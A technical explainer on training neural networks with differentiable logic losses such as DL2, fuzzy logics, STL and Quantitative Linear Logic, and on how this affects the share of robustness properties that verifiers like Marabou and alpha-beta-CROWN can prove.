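# Training with differentiable logic losses and its effect on formal verification success

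## Properties, logic losses, attacks and verifiers

A differentiable logic translates a requirement on a neural network, such as "no small change to this image changes the label", into a loss function whose value falls as the network comes closer to meeting the requirement. Gradient descent can then reduce this loss together with the ordinary training error. Verification is a separate discipline, in which a program tries to prove that a trained network meets the requirement on every input the requirement covers. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) describes a "continuous verification cycle" that combines the two by retraining the network on the requirement whenever the proof fails, then trying to verify it again.

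Retraining matters because ordinary training rarely produces networks that a verifier can prove anything about. When Casadio and colleagues trained accurate image classifiers in the usual way, their verifier could prove robustness to small changes for at most 1.5% of the test images. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that a network cannot learn a robustness requirement from data alone, because the requirement covers inputs that appear nowhere in the data set.

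### Networks, regions and properties

The networks in this literature are mostly stacks of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds constants, and applies a simple non-linear function, usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which maps z to max(0, z). *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives the example max(0, 2x + 1), which is zero until x reaches −1/2 and then rises in a straight line. A ReLU is therefore either off (negative input, output zero) or on (positive input, output equal to input). For any fixed choice of which units are on and which are off, the whole network is a single linear formula, and most verification methods use this. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest logit. Softmax can turn the logits into probabilities that sum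 to one.

A property is a requirement of the form

$$\forall x:\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x)),$$

where f is the network, the precondition P picks out a region of inputs, and the postcondition Q is a formula about the outputs. A counterexample is an input inside the region for which Q fails. In Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, the regions are boxes, with a lower and an upper limit for each input.

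For images, the box is usually centred on a data point x̂ and has half-width ε, so each pixel can move up or down by at most ε. Small boxes around known images serve as a substitute for a mathematical definition of "all realistic images", which nobody has. A proof for these boxes does not cover images outside them. Even the corners of a single box are too many to check one at a time, since a 28 × 28 greyscale image has 784 pixels and its box therefore has 2 to the power 784 corners.

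For controllers, the box comes instead from the meaning of the sensor readings. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, is a network that advises an aircraft on avoiding a collision. It reads five measurements, including the distance and angle to an intruding aircraft, and picks one of five advisories: weak left, strong left, weak right, strong right or "clear of conflict". One of its properties requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Any of the other four advisories is allowed, so Q amounts to an "or" over them. Formulas of this kind are the reason for using a logic, since standard robust training methods cannot express an "or".

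Three robustness properties recur in the experiments. Write c for the true class of x̂, and let x range over the box around x̂.

*Strong classification robustness* requires the score of the true class to stay at or above a threshold: f(x)_c ≥ τ.

*Classification robustness* requires the true class to stay on top: f(x)_c ≥ f(x)_i for every class i.

*Standard robustness* requires the output to move by at most δ: ‖f(x) − f(x̂)‖ ≤ δ.

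Despite its name, strong classification robustness does not always imply classification robustness. It does when the scores are probabilities and τ exceeds 0.5, because no other class can then score higher than the true one, and Casadio and colleagues recommend such thresholds for this reason. The implication fails for logits, which have no fixed sum. A network that gives the true class a logit of 0.8 and another class a logit of 3 meets a threshold of 0.7 but misclassifies the image. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, define strong classification robustness on logits, with thresholds of 0.7 and 0.6, and treat classification robustness as the more demanding property. Softmax converts logits to probabilities, but some verifiers have difficulty with it. The verifier Casadio and colleagues used could not handle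 softmax, so they replaced it with a function that clips each score to the range −100 to 100.

Standard robustness doesn't depend on the true class, so a network that ignores its input and always returns the same scores satisfies it. A network can also satisfy it while the predicted label changes, if the top two scores are close. With probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, a change of 0.02 in each is enough. Classification robustness is stricter about correctness, because x̂ lies in its own box and a network that misclassifies x̂ therefore fails the property there. Casadio and colleagues also study Lipschitz robustness, which requires the output to move by at most L times the distance the input moved. It implies standard robustness with δ = εL, and it is harder to satisfy because it also restricts how far the output can move when the input moves very little.

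### The training objective

Training with a logic loss keeps the ordinary prediction loss and adds a second term to it. In the form that Flinkow and colleagues used in 2026, the weights θ of the network minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(\hat x,\hat y)}\Big[\,L_{\text{pred}}(\hat y, f_\theta(\hat x)) \;+\; \lambda \max_{x \in B_\varepsilon(\hat x)} L_\phi(\hat y, f_\theta(x))\Big],$$

where ŷ is the label of x̂, B_ε(x̂) is the box around x̂, and L_φ is the logic loss for the property φ, which a differentiable logic computes from the formula by turning its comparisons and connectives into arithmetic. The first term measures error at the data point itself. The second measures how badly the property fails at the worst point in the box. Ordinary adversarial training has a similar shape, but there the worst-case term is the prediction loss, so the only requirement it can express is "stay correct".

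The weight λ controls how strongly the property loss influences training relative to the prediction loss. A fixed λ would favour logics that produce larger values. Flinkow and colleagues recompute λ during training from the sizes of the two gradients, so that the weighted gradient of the property loss is half as large as that of the prediction loss for every logic. They did not tune settings separately for each logic, which makes the comparison even-handed but could understate how well a logic performs with settings suited to it.

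The difficulty sits in the word "max". No one can evaluate the logic loss at every point of a box with 784 dimensions, so training relies on a search for a bad point. Whatever point the search returns, its loss is at most the true maximum. Training therefore pushes down an underestimate of the worst case, and how serious the underestimate is depends on how good the search is. (Training on proved bounds, a rival method, pushes down an overestimate instead.)

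### Projected gradient descent and AutoPGD

The search has a name, an attack, because researchers first developed it to fool classifiers. The simplest version computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed, and moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps:

1. Start at x̂ or at a random point in the region.
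2. Compute the gradient of the logic loss with respect to the input.
3. Move each coordinate by a fixed step size in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project back into the region. For a box this means clipping: any coordinate that has left its permitted interval goes back to the nearest end of it.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps, then restart from another point if the budget allows.

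Flinkow and colleagues allowed 20 steps and two restarts for the 28 × 28 greyscale images in their 2026 experiments. The procedure does not require the box to be a cube, and their 2025 framework uses the same idea for boxes with different limits in each coordinate, which controllers need.

For example, suppose a small network takes an input x in [−1, 1] and outputs y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the property is y ≤ 1.5. The first unit outputs x when x is positive and the second outputs −x when x is negative, so y = |x|. Its maximum is 1, so the property holds. Suppose PGD starts at x = 0.3 and maximizes y with a step size of 0.25. It moves to 0.55, 0.8 and then 1.05, which clipping returns to 1. Further steps leave x at 1, so the attack correctly finds no violation.

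A failed attack does not prove that a property holds, as the same network shows. The property y ≤ 0.5 is false for this network, since x = 1 is a counterexample. An attack that starts at the centre of the region, x = 0, misses it because common training software assigns a ReLU a slope of zero at exactly zero, so the gradient vanishes and the attack never moves. A random start would fix this case, but in larger networks the search can stall in many other places, on flat stretches of the loss or at a local peak below the true maximum.

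PGD is also sensitive to its step size. If the steps are too large, the search bounces between the walls of the box, and if they are too small, it runs out of iterations before it gets far enough. AutoPGD, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, adjusts the step size during the search. It starts with a step equal to the full width of the box and adds momentum, so each move keeps part of the previous move's direction. At set checkpoints, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best value has stopped improving at the current step size. The search therefore explores widely at first and refines later, and the user only has to choose the number of steps. Flinkow and colleagues adopted AutoPGD because earlier work had shown that badly chosen parameters for plain PGD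 can make a network look more robust than it is. AutoPGD is still a search, so the caveat about failed attacks also applies to it.

### How a verifier proves a property

A verifier has to deal with the whole region at once, and it starts by bounding the network's output. Given the interval in which each input lies, it works layer by layer, computing an interval that must contain each unit's output, up to the final output. If the worst end of that last interval satisfies the property, the property holds everywhere in the region.

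In the two-ReLU example, x lies in [−1, 1], so ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both lie in [0, 1]. Adding the two intervals gives [0, 2]. The upper end is above 1.5, so the bound is too loose to prove the property, although the property is true. This happens because interval arithmetic treats the inputs to the two units as independent, although both are x. A sum of 2 would require x = 1 in the first unit and x = −1 in the second.

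Splitting repairs this. The sign of x decides which unit is on, so the verifier treats the two cases separately:

- If x ≥ 0, the second unit outputs 0 and the first outputs x, so y ≤ 1.
- If x ≤ 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, so y ≤ 1.

The two cases cover the whole region and the bound holds in both, so the verifier has a proof. In general, a verifier only needs to split on unstable ReLUs, whose input can be either positive or negative within the region, because a unit that stays on or off throughout has only one case. Each split can double the number of cases, so 30 unstable units could produce about a billion. Verifiers avoid most of that work by using branch and bound. They compute bounds after every split, discard any case where the bound proves the property, and split only the remaining cases further.

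Tighter bounds reduce the need for splitting. Instead of an interval, a verifier can bound each ReLU from above with a linear function of x. Over [−1, 1], the line (x + 1)/2 lies on or above ReLU(x), and (1 − x)/2 lies on or above ReLU(−x). The x terms cancel when the two lines are added, so their sum is 1 for every x and the property follows without splitting. The fastest current tools rely on linear bounds of this kind. However, each unstable unit leaves some slack between the line and the true function, and over many layers the slack accumulates until the bound is too loose to be useful, like the interval bound of 2 above.

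A complete verifier settles every case if it has enough time. PyRAT's developers describe their tool as complete for ReLU networks in their entry in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. An incomplete verifier, such as one that computes bounds and never splits, may fail to prove a true property. Both kinds should be sound, meaning they never report a false property as proved.

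Every run ends in one of three verdicts. The verifier proves the property, refutes it with a counterexample, or returns "unknown", usually because it ran out of time. Even a complete verifier can return "unknown" under a time limit, and the limits in this field can be short. Flinkow and colleagues, for example, allowed 30 seconds per region in 2026. An "unknown" verdict does not show whether the property holds.

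A proof may also not hold for the deployed network. Cordeiro and colleagues note that verifiers work on an exported copy of the network, and that many assume exact real arithmetic while the deployed network uses rounded numbers. This difference hardly matters when a property holds by a wide margin, but it can change the verdict when the margin is small.

### Marabou, alpha-beta-CROWN and the state of the tools

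The verifier Marabou combines linear programming, which handles the linear constraints, with satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solving, a software verification technique that searches through logical cases. Casadio and colleagues used Marabou in 2021. Flinkow and colleagues used it in 2026 because it accepts a broader class of properties than some other solvers, and they ran it through Vehicle, a language for writing properties that lets the same formula be used for both training and verification.

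The other tool, alpha-beta-CROWN, uses graphics processors (GPUs) to compute linear bounds for branch and bound. "Alpha" refers to tuning the bounding lines by gradient ascent to make them as tight as possible, and "beta" to a method for including each split's decisions in the bounds. For smaller networks, the tool can also use an exact integer-programming solver.

Developers have compared their tools at the annual VNN-COMP competition since 2020. The organisers run all entries on cloud machines of equal cost. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong verdict loses 150, and "unknown" earns nothing. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest results. Alpha-beta-CROWN came first, as it had in 2025, and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or about 94%,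 with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, a new tool that a team at Stony Brook University produced in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108 instances. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved 2,575 instances in 2025, but the two totals are not directly comparable because the main track has since grown from 16 benchmarks to 24. In both years the organisers observed that the leading tools use the same method, which combines GPU-computed linear bounds with branch and bound.

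SuperSimple, one of the weaker entries, is a deliberately minimal baseline that runs a PGD attack and then tries linear bounds without any splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, close to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982. Part of the gap comes from hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a GPU. The results still fit the account above, in which an attack that takes little compute settles most of the false properties, and most of the effort goes into proving the true ones.

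Even the best tools leave some cases unsolved. Konstantin Kaulen, who contributed a benchmark of image classifiers trained specifically to be verifiable, ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 60,000 robustness properties with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and it timed out on 2,994. On one of the six networks, it timed out on 14% of properties. The tools also make errors. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result or missing counterexample for alpha-beta-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which finished fourth.

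Marabou appears in neither year's results, so the competition gives no direct measure of how far it trails the leaders. This matters because the experiments on logic losses use Marabou, with short time limits and deliberately small networks. Even at that scale, Flinkow and colleagues needed almost nine days of computing for verification, compared with less than four for training. A faster tool might well resolve some of the regions that Marabou left unknown after 30 seconds, so a reported share of proved regions is best read as a lower bound on the share where the property holds.

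### The question

To measure the effect of a logic loss, two networks with the same architecture are trained on the same data set, one with the prediction loss alone (the baseline) and one with the logic loss added. The same verifier then tries to prove the same property for each network on the same test regions, under the same time limit. The logic loss improves verification success if the verifier proves the property on a larger share of the regions for the second network than for the baseline. Regions where an attack finds no counterexample or the verifier returns "unknown" do not count as proved.

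A gain over the baseline of Flinkow and colleagues could come from the logic loss or from adversarial training, because the baseline has neither. The network trained with a logic sees worst-case points during training, and a logical formula determines what counts as worst. Comparing several logics under the same attack helps to separate the two effects, because the translation of the formula changes while the attack budget stays fixed. A cleaner control would be a network trained on worst-case points with the ordinary prediction loss, at least for classification robustness, where training with that loss already serves the same goal.

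## How each logic turns a property into a loss

A differentiable logic computes the logic loss by turning each comparison in the property, such as y₁ ≥ y₂, into a number and then combining those numbers with one arithmetic operation for "and" and another for "or".

The formula leaves out the words "for every input in the region" because the attack handles them. Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019) explain in *DL2* that if a loss had one term for leaving the box and another for breaking the property, the terms would differ in size and gradient descent would tend to optimize only one of them. They therefore remove the box from the formula and enforce it by projection.

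### DL2

DL2, short for "Deep Learning with Differentiable Logic", uses the numbers from 0 upwards. Zero means true, and a larger number means a worse violation, so the value can serve directly as a loss. For numbers t and t′ and formulas A and B, the rules are:

$$L(t \le t') = \max(t - t',\, 0), \qquad L(A \wedge B) = L(A) + L(B), \qquad L(A \vee B) = L(A)\cdot L(B).$$

A sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if every term is zero, and a product is zero if any factor is. The loss is therefore 0 when the formula holds and positive otherwise, which is the central theorem of the DL2 paper.

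DL2 has no operation for "not". Every formula that holds has the value 0, whether it holds narrowly or by a wide margin, so the value doesn't show how badly the formula's negation fails. Instead, DL2 rewrites "not (t ≤ t′)" as "t′ < t", and "not (A and B)" as "(not A) or (not B)". *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) attributes this restriction to the range chosen for DL2.

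The product rule for "or" makes the loss very sensitive to scale. The postcondition of the ACAS Xu property described earlier is an "or" of four parts. If each part is violated by 0.1, the loss is 0.0001 and its slope with respect to each part is 0.001. If each part is violated by 10, the loss is 10,000 and the slope is 1,000.

### Four fuzzy logics

Fuzzy logics are much older than neural network verification. They express truth as a number from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and subtracting that number from 1 gives a loss. They usually have no rule for comparing two quantities, so researchers who want to train with them have to add one. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024), in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, use

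$$[\,t \le t'\,] = 1 - \frac{\max(t - t',\, 0)}{|t| + |t'|}.$$

This measures the violation relative to the size of the numbers. The false statements 21 ≤ 20 and 21,000 ≤ 20,000 both get a truth value of about 0.976, whereas DL2 gives them losses of 1 and 1,000.

The formula works for probabilities, which the networks in that paper output, but it has a flaw for logits. If t is positive and t′ is negative, the numerator and denominator are equal, so the truth value is 0 however far apart the two scores are. The gradient is then zero at some of the worst violations.

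The four fuzzy logics in the experiments differ in how they combine truth values. The table shows the result of each logic's "and" for a = 0.4 and b = 0.5, and the slope of that result with respect to a and b.

| Logic | a and b | a or b | 0.4 and 0.5 | Slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | 0.40 | 1 and 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) | 0 | 0 and 0 |
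| Product | ab | a + b − ab | 0.20 | 0.50 and 0.40 |
| Yager, r = 2 | max(1 − √((1 − a)² + (1 − b)²), 0) | min(√(a² + b²), 1) | 0.22 | 0.77 and 0.64 |

Yager's logic is a family of logics with a parameter r. It replaces the squares and the square root with r-th powers and an r-th root. It is the same as Łukasiewicz logic at r = 1 and approaches Gödel logic as r grows.

Some of these operations are flat where a gradient would be most useful for training. Łukasiewicz "and" is constant whenever a + b is below 1, which is half of all possible pairs. Yager's "and" with r = 2 is constant on about a fifth of them. The product is never flat inside the range, but its gradient with respect to a is b, so when both conjuncts are badly violated, both gradients are close to zero.

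In Łukasiewicz logic, the loss for an "or" can be zero even though the property is false. If two comparisons both fail with a truth value of 0.9, the values add up to more than 1, so their "or" counts as fully true. Yager's "or" with r = 2 gives the same result. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) accordingly lists Łukasiewicz logic as failing to agree with ordinary true-or-false logic.

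### The signal-temporal-logic metric

Signal temporal logic (STL) describes how a system should behave over time, for example that a robot should keep returning to two places every four seconds. In *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020) wanted a score for such tasks that a reinforcement learning algorithm could use as a reward. Their algorithm tried many controllers and moved towards those with better scores. The experiments on verified networks use properties that don't involve time, and borrow only the rules for "and", "or" and "not".

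The score ρ can be any real number. It is zero or positive when the formula holds and negative when it fails. The comparison t ≤ t′ has the score t′ − t, so a comfortable margin scores higher than a narrow one, and "not" simply changes the sign. To combine M scores with "and", let ρ_min be the lowest and let ρ̃ᵢ = (ρᵢ − ρ_min)/ρ_min. The combined score is

$$\frac{\sum_i \rho_{\min}\, e^{\tilde\rho_i} e^{\nu\tilde\rho_i}}{\sum_i e^{\nu\tilde\rho_i}} \;\text{ if } \rho_{\min}<0, \qquad \frac{\sum_i \rho_i\, e^{-\nu\tilde\rho_i}}{\sum_i e^{-\nu\tilde\rho_i}} \;\text{ if } \rho_{\min}>0,$$

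and 0 if ρ_min = 0. Both expressions are weighted averages in which the lowest score has the largest weight. The parameter ν controls how strongly it dominates, and the average approaches the plain minimum as ν grows. "Or" follows by negating the scores, applying "and" and negating the result. To use the score as a loss, Flinkow and colleagues changed its sign in their 2026 experiments.

For any ν, the sign of the combined score correctly shows whether the "and" holds, but dividing by ρ_min causes problems when ρ_min is near zero. Classification robustness compares the true class with every class. If that includes the true class itself, that comparison always scores exactly 0, so the whole "and" scores 0 whenever the other comparisons hold. Flinkow and colleagues therefore could not use this form of the property with STL.

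### Quantitative Linear Logic

Quantitative Linear Logic, or QLL, which Flinkow and colleagues tested in May 2026, starts from the observation that losses, logits and entropies are quantities that people normally add. Its template is linear logic, a system from the 1980s with two kinds of "and": one for independent statements and one for statements that share the same context. In QLL, addition plays the first role. The natural candidate for the second is the maximum of the two losses, which is not smooth, so QLL replaces it with a smooth approximation:

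$$a \wedge b = \tfrac{1}{p}\log\left(e^{pa} + e^{pb}\right), \qquad a \vee b = -\tfrac{1}{p}\log\left(e^{-pa} + e^{-pb}\right).$$

Training uses this smooth pair. A loss can be any real number, and zero or below counts as true. The comparison t ≤ t′ has the loss t − t′. As the "hardness" p grows, "and" approaches the maximum and "or" approaches the minimum. Both operations are associative for every p, and addition distributes over them, as it does over the exact maximum and minimum.

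The derivative of the "and" with respect to a is e^{pa}/(e^{pa} + e^{pb}), and the derivatives with respect to a and b sum to 1. The more violated conjunct gets the larger share of the gradient, and neither share is ever exactly zero. For "or", the part closest to holding gets the larger share, which is sensible because only one part has to hold.

In QLL, the implication "if A then B" has the loss b − a, where a and b are the losses of A and B. This differs from the ordinary meaning of "if" because it requires B to be at least as true as A. For example, if A has the loss −3 and B has the loss −1, both hold, but the implication has the loss +2. DL2 rewrites the implication as "(not A) or B", which has the ordinary meaning but lets training reduce the loss by making A false.

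### One property under four logics

Suppose a classifier has three classes and the first is correct. The property is "y₁ ≥ y₂ and y₁ ≥ y₃". When the scores (y₁, y₂, y₃) are (2, 2.5, 1), the second class has the highest score, so the first comparison fails by 0.5 and the other holds by 1. Raising y₁ to 3 makes the property true, with margins of 0.5 and 2.

| Logic | Loss at (2, 2.5, 1) | Loss at (3, 2.5, 1) | Gradient once the property holds |
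|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 0.50 | 0 | Zero |
| Product logic | 0.11 | 0 | Zero |
| STL, ν = 1 | 0.48 | −0.57 | Non-zero |
| QLL, p = 1 | 0.70 | −0.30 | Non-zero |

In DL2, the loss at the first point is max(0.5, 0) + max(−1, 0) = 0.5. A gradient step raises y₁ and lowers y₂ but leaves y₃ unchanged, because the comparison involving y₃ already holds. At the second point, both terms and their gradients are zero.

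Product logic gives the failed comparison a truth value of 1 − 0.5/4.5, or about 0.89, and the other a value of 1. Their product is 0.89, so the loss is 0.11. The other three fuzzy logics give the same loss, since they also leave a value unchanged when they combine it with 1. Their losses differ only when at least two comparisons fail. At the second point, both comparisons have a truth value of 1, so the loss is 0, and the gradient is zero again.

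QLL gives log(e^{0.5} + e^{−1}) ≈ 0.70 at the first point. About 82% of the gradient goes to the failed comparison and 18% to the one that holds. At the second point the loss is log(e^{−0.5} + e^{−2}) ≈ −0.30, and the split is the same because it depends only on the gap between y₂ and y₃. Raising y₁ further would still lower the loss.

STL also keeps a gradient, but part of it points the wrong way. If y₃ falls from 1 to 0.9 at the second point, the network satisfies the property by a larger margin, yet the loss rises from −0.571 to −0.563. This follows from the conditions that Varnai and Dimarogonas set. When all scores are equal, raising one must raise the combined score. But as the other scores grow without limit, the combined score must return to the lowest score, so it must fall at some stage. The effect is strong at ν = 1 and almost disappears at the second point by ν = 5. This is consistent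 with Flinkow and colleagues' observation that STL's gradient differs from that of the true maximum more than QLL's does.

### What softness costs

QLL's smoothness makes it inexact. If both comparisons hold by 0.5, each has a loss of −0.5, and at hardness p = 1 their "and" has a loss of log(2e^{−0.5}) ≈ +0.19, which is positive even though the property holds. At p = 5 the loss is −0.36, which has the right sign.

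The QLL loss of an "and" of n comparisons is at least the largest of their losses and exceeds it by at most (log n)/p. A loss of zero or below therefore proves that the property holds at that point, but the property may also hold when the loss is as high as (log n)/p. With nine rival classes and p = 5, that limit is 0.44. For "or", the error goes in the other direction, so the loss can be negative even when the property is false. For example, two alternatives that both fail by 0.5 get a loss of −0.19 at p = 1.

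The soundness theorem for QLL avoids these errors by taking the limit p = ∞, where the two operations are the true maximum and minimum. Under the theorem, a formula holds exactly when its loss in that limit is at most zero, provided that "if" in the formula has the meaning QLL gives it. The theorem therefore does not apply to the finite p used in training. Flinkow and colleagues list this as the biggest limitation of their theory, since they have not proved a bound that links the loss at test time to satisfaction of the exact property.

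A large p brings the loss closer to the exact property but removes much of the benefit of smoothness. In the worked example, the comparison with y₃ gets 18% of the gradient at p = 1, about 0.06% at p = 5, and less than one part in a million at p = 10. All three shares are nonzero, but the last is unlikely to affect training.

In *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026) take a different approach to the gap at finite p. They consider it a mistake to ask for a yes-or-no verdict, and they define a graded notion of proof in which a formula is provable to a degree. Their theorem states that this degree equals e^(−loss). This gives every value of the loss a logical meaning, but a low loss does not prove that the ordinary property holds throughout a region.

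They also criticise DL2's theorem on the grounds that a loss is never exactly 0 in practice. That is too strong for a single input, since DL2's loss was exactly 0 at the second point above, where the property held with some margin. The criticism is fairer for the average loss over a training set, which is nearly always above 0 because some input violates the property. DL2's theorem does not establish what a small positive average implies.

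One case connects QLL to ordinary training. Flinkow and colleagues write classification robustness so that the true class c is compared with every class, including itself. At p = 1, the QLL loss is then

$$\log \sum_i e^{\,y_i - y_c} = -\log \frac{e^{\,y_c}}{\sum_i e^{\,y_i}},$$

which is the cross-entropy loss, the usual prediction loss for classifiers. For this property, then, QLL with p = 1 adds nothing to the ordinary adversarial training described earlier except the weighting between the two terms. For other values of p, it is the same loss with the logits multiplied by p and the result divided by p.

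This form of the property also changes two of the conclusions above. The loss is always positive, however well the property holds, because comparing the true class with itself adds e⁰ = 1 to the sum. The gradient shrinks roughly exponentially as the margin grows, instead of staying at full strength, but it never reaches zero.

### Why no "and" has every desirable feature

When "and" is the plain minimum, improving one conjunct may not change the result. For example, if two comparisons both have an STL score of −1, raising one to −0.5 leaves the minimum at −1, so the loss stays the same. Varnai and Dimarogonas call this the shadowing problem. An "and" is *shadow-lifting* if, whenever all conjuncts have the same non-zero score, raising any one of them raises the result. Formally, each partial derivative must be positive at such points.

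Two other features come from logic. An "and" is *idempotent* if "A and A" has the same value as A, so repeating a requirement changes nothing. It is *associative* if "(A and B) and C" has the same value as "A and (B and C)".

No "and" can have all three features. To see why, take higher scores as truer and compare the two lists

1, 1, 1 + ε  and  1, 1 + ε, 1 + ε,

where ε is a small positive number. Associativity permits combining the two equal entries in each list first, and idempotence reduces each pair to a single entry. Both lists then become "1 and 1 + ε", so they must have the same value. But the second list improves on three equal scores in two places and the first in only one, so shadow-lifting requires a higher value for the second.

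The theorem needs all three conditions. Without idempotence it is false, because DL2's addition is both associative and shadow-lifting. Varnai and Dimarogonas mention only associativity and shadow-lifting when they state the theorem, although their example also relies on idempotence, and Flinkow and colleagues repeat this shorter version in the 2024 comparison. Affeldt and colleagues, who formalised these logics in the proof assistant Rocq, include all three conditions.

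The logics therefore differ in what they give up:

- DL2 and product logic give up idempotence. Writing a requirement twice doubles its DL2 loss.
- Gödel logic gives up shadow-lifting, since its "and" is the minimum.
- Łukasiewicz and Yager logic give up both.
- STL gives up associativity. At ν = 1, the scores 1, 1 and 2 combine to 1.27 if the first two are grouped, to 1.12 if the last two are, and to 1.16 if all three are combined at once.
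- QLL gives up idempotence, but by a fixed amount: "A and A" exceeds A by (log 2)/p.

Varnai and Dimarogonas also show that an "and" cannot be smooth everywhere, idempotent and always correct in sign. If one score is 0 and the other is positive, the combined score must be 0, because it changes sign there. The combined score is therefore flat along both axes approaching the point where both scores are 0. A smooth function that is flat in both directions at that point is also flat along the diagonal there, but idempotence requires "ε and ε" to equal ε. STL's "and" has a kink at that point, while QLL's is smooth there but is neither idempotent nor always correct in sign.

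### Features expected to help verification

Shadow-lifting should matter most for properties with many conjuncts. A verifier proves classification robustness only if the true class scores higher than every other class throughout the region, so neglecting one of those comparisons in training can prevent a proof. Gödel logic gives a gradient only to the worst comparison at each step. The others can still receive one when they become the worst, so progress should be slower or less even, but training need not fail.

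A loss can be flat while the property fails or once it holds. The first kind of flatness can stop training before the network satisfies the property. Fischer and colleagues give the example of requiring two numbers to both equal 1. From the starting point (0.2, 0.2), a loss in the style of Łukasiewicz logic has zero gradient, while DL2's loss, |x₀ − 1| + |x₁ − 1|, pushes both numbers upwards. DL2's "and" avoids the first problem, but its loss is still flat once the property holds, as are fuzzy logic losses with the comparison rule above.

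A loss that is flat once the property holds affects both halves of training. An attack that tries to raise the loss has no gradient to follow towards a violation when the loss is zero all around it. Fischer and colleagues avoided part of this problem by having their attack reduce the loss of the negated property. At (3, 2.5, 1) the negation is "y₁ < y₂ or y₁ < y₃", whose DL2 loss is 0.5 × 2 = 1, with a usable gradient. The 2026 experiments instead define the worst point as the one that maximises the loss of the property itself, and under DL2 that loss has no gradient at (3, 2.5, 1).

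The negated loss does not help with the weight update. If the attack returns a point where the property holds, DL2's gradient is exactly zero, so it does not change the weights, however narrow the margin. STL and QLL still reward a larger margin. The gradient balancing that Flinkow and colleagues use increases this difference because it can scale up a small gradient but not a zero one.

A larger margin should help because a verifier's bounds overshoot. In the two-ReLU example of the previous section, the interval bound was too loose to prove y ≤ 1.5, but it would have proved y ≤ 2 without splitting. The verifier can quickly prove a property that the network satisfies by more than this overshoot, but it may run out of time when the margin is narrow. DL2 can provide the same advantage as STL and QLL if the user adds the margin explicitly, by training on y₁ ≥ y₂ + 1 instead of y₁ ≥ y₂.

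Flinkow and colleagues offer two further hypotheses for why QLL might lead to more proofs. One is that its range matches that of the cross-entropy loss it is added to. The other is that its "and" and "or" approach the true maximum and minimum, so the network trains on something close to the formula the verifier checks. They acknowledge that their experiments cannot fully separate the two effects.

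Strong classification robustness allows a cleaner comparison because it has a single threshold τ and involves no "and" or "or". STL and QLL both give it the loss τ − y_c, while DL2 gives it max(τ − y_c, 0). If networks trained with DL2 yield fewer proofs on this property, the cause must be the cut-off at zero, not shadow-lifting or the shape of the "and".

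## How verified success is counted and reported

To test whether one logic leads to more proofs than another, researchers need a score for each trained network. Casadio and colleagues defined three such scores, and Flinkow and colleagues used all of them in their 2024 comparison of logics.

### Three measures

Random-sample satisfaction estimates how often an ordinary user would avoid a violation. Attack-based satisfaction measures how often an attacker fails to find one. Verified satisfaction measures how often none exists. Let X be the set of test points and B_ε(x̂) the box around x̂, and let P(x) say that the network's output at x meets the postcondition. The symbol **1**[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The three scores are then

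$$\text{random-sample} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{\hat x\in X}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x\in S(\hat x)}\mathbf 1[P(x)],$$

$$\text{attack-based} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{\hat x\in X}\mathbf 1[P(A(\hat x))],$$

$$\text{verified} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{\hat x\in X}\mathbf 1[\forall x\in B_\varepsilon(\hat x):\,P(x)],$$

where S(x̂) contains n points drawn uniformly from the box and A(x̂) is the point that the attack returns. The papers call these scores constraint accuracy (CAcc), constraint security (CSec) and constraint satisfaction (CSat). The DL2 paper is an exception, since it uses "constraint accuracy" for the attack-based score.

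The last formula depends on whether the property actually holds, whereas papers report the share of regions for which the verifier found a proof. If the verifier is sound, this share is a lower bound on the formula's value.

A property that holds at every point of a box also holds at the random points and at the attack's point, so for the same network and regions, verified satisfaction cannot exceed the random-point score or the attack-based score. Casadio and colleagues note that neither of those two scores bounds the other. The attack-based score is usually lower, but the 2024 comparison has a clear exception. It includes a property for small photographs under which, for example, a network that gives "cat" a high probability must rate "dog" above "frog". For the network trained with Gödel logic, 65% of random points satisfied the property, compared with 86% of the points that the attack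 chose. The attack depends on the loss it tries to raise, and on at least 21% of the images it missed a violation that one random point exposed.

Random sampling is normally far too weak to be informative. With it, Casadio and colleagues measured 100% for standard robustness and over 98% for strong classification robustness, and did not discuss the results further. To see why such figures are so high, suppose a score is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, with every weight of size w. An attacker who moves each pixel by ε in the harmful direction lowers the score by 784wε. Independent random moves mostly cancel, so their total is typically about 16wε, 48 times smaller.

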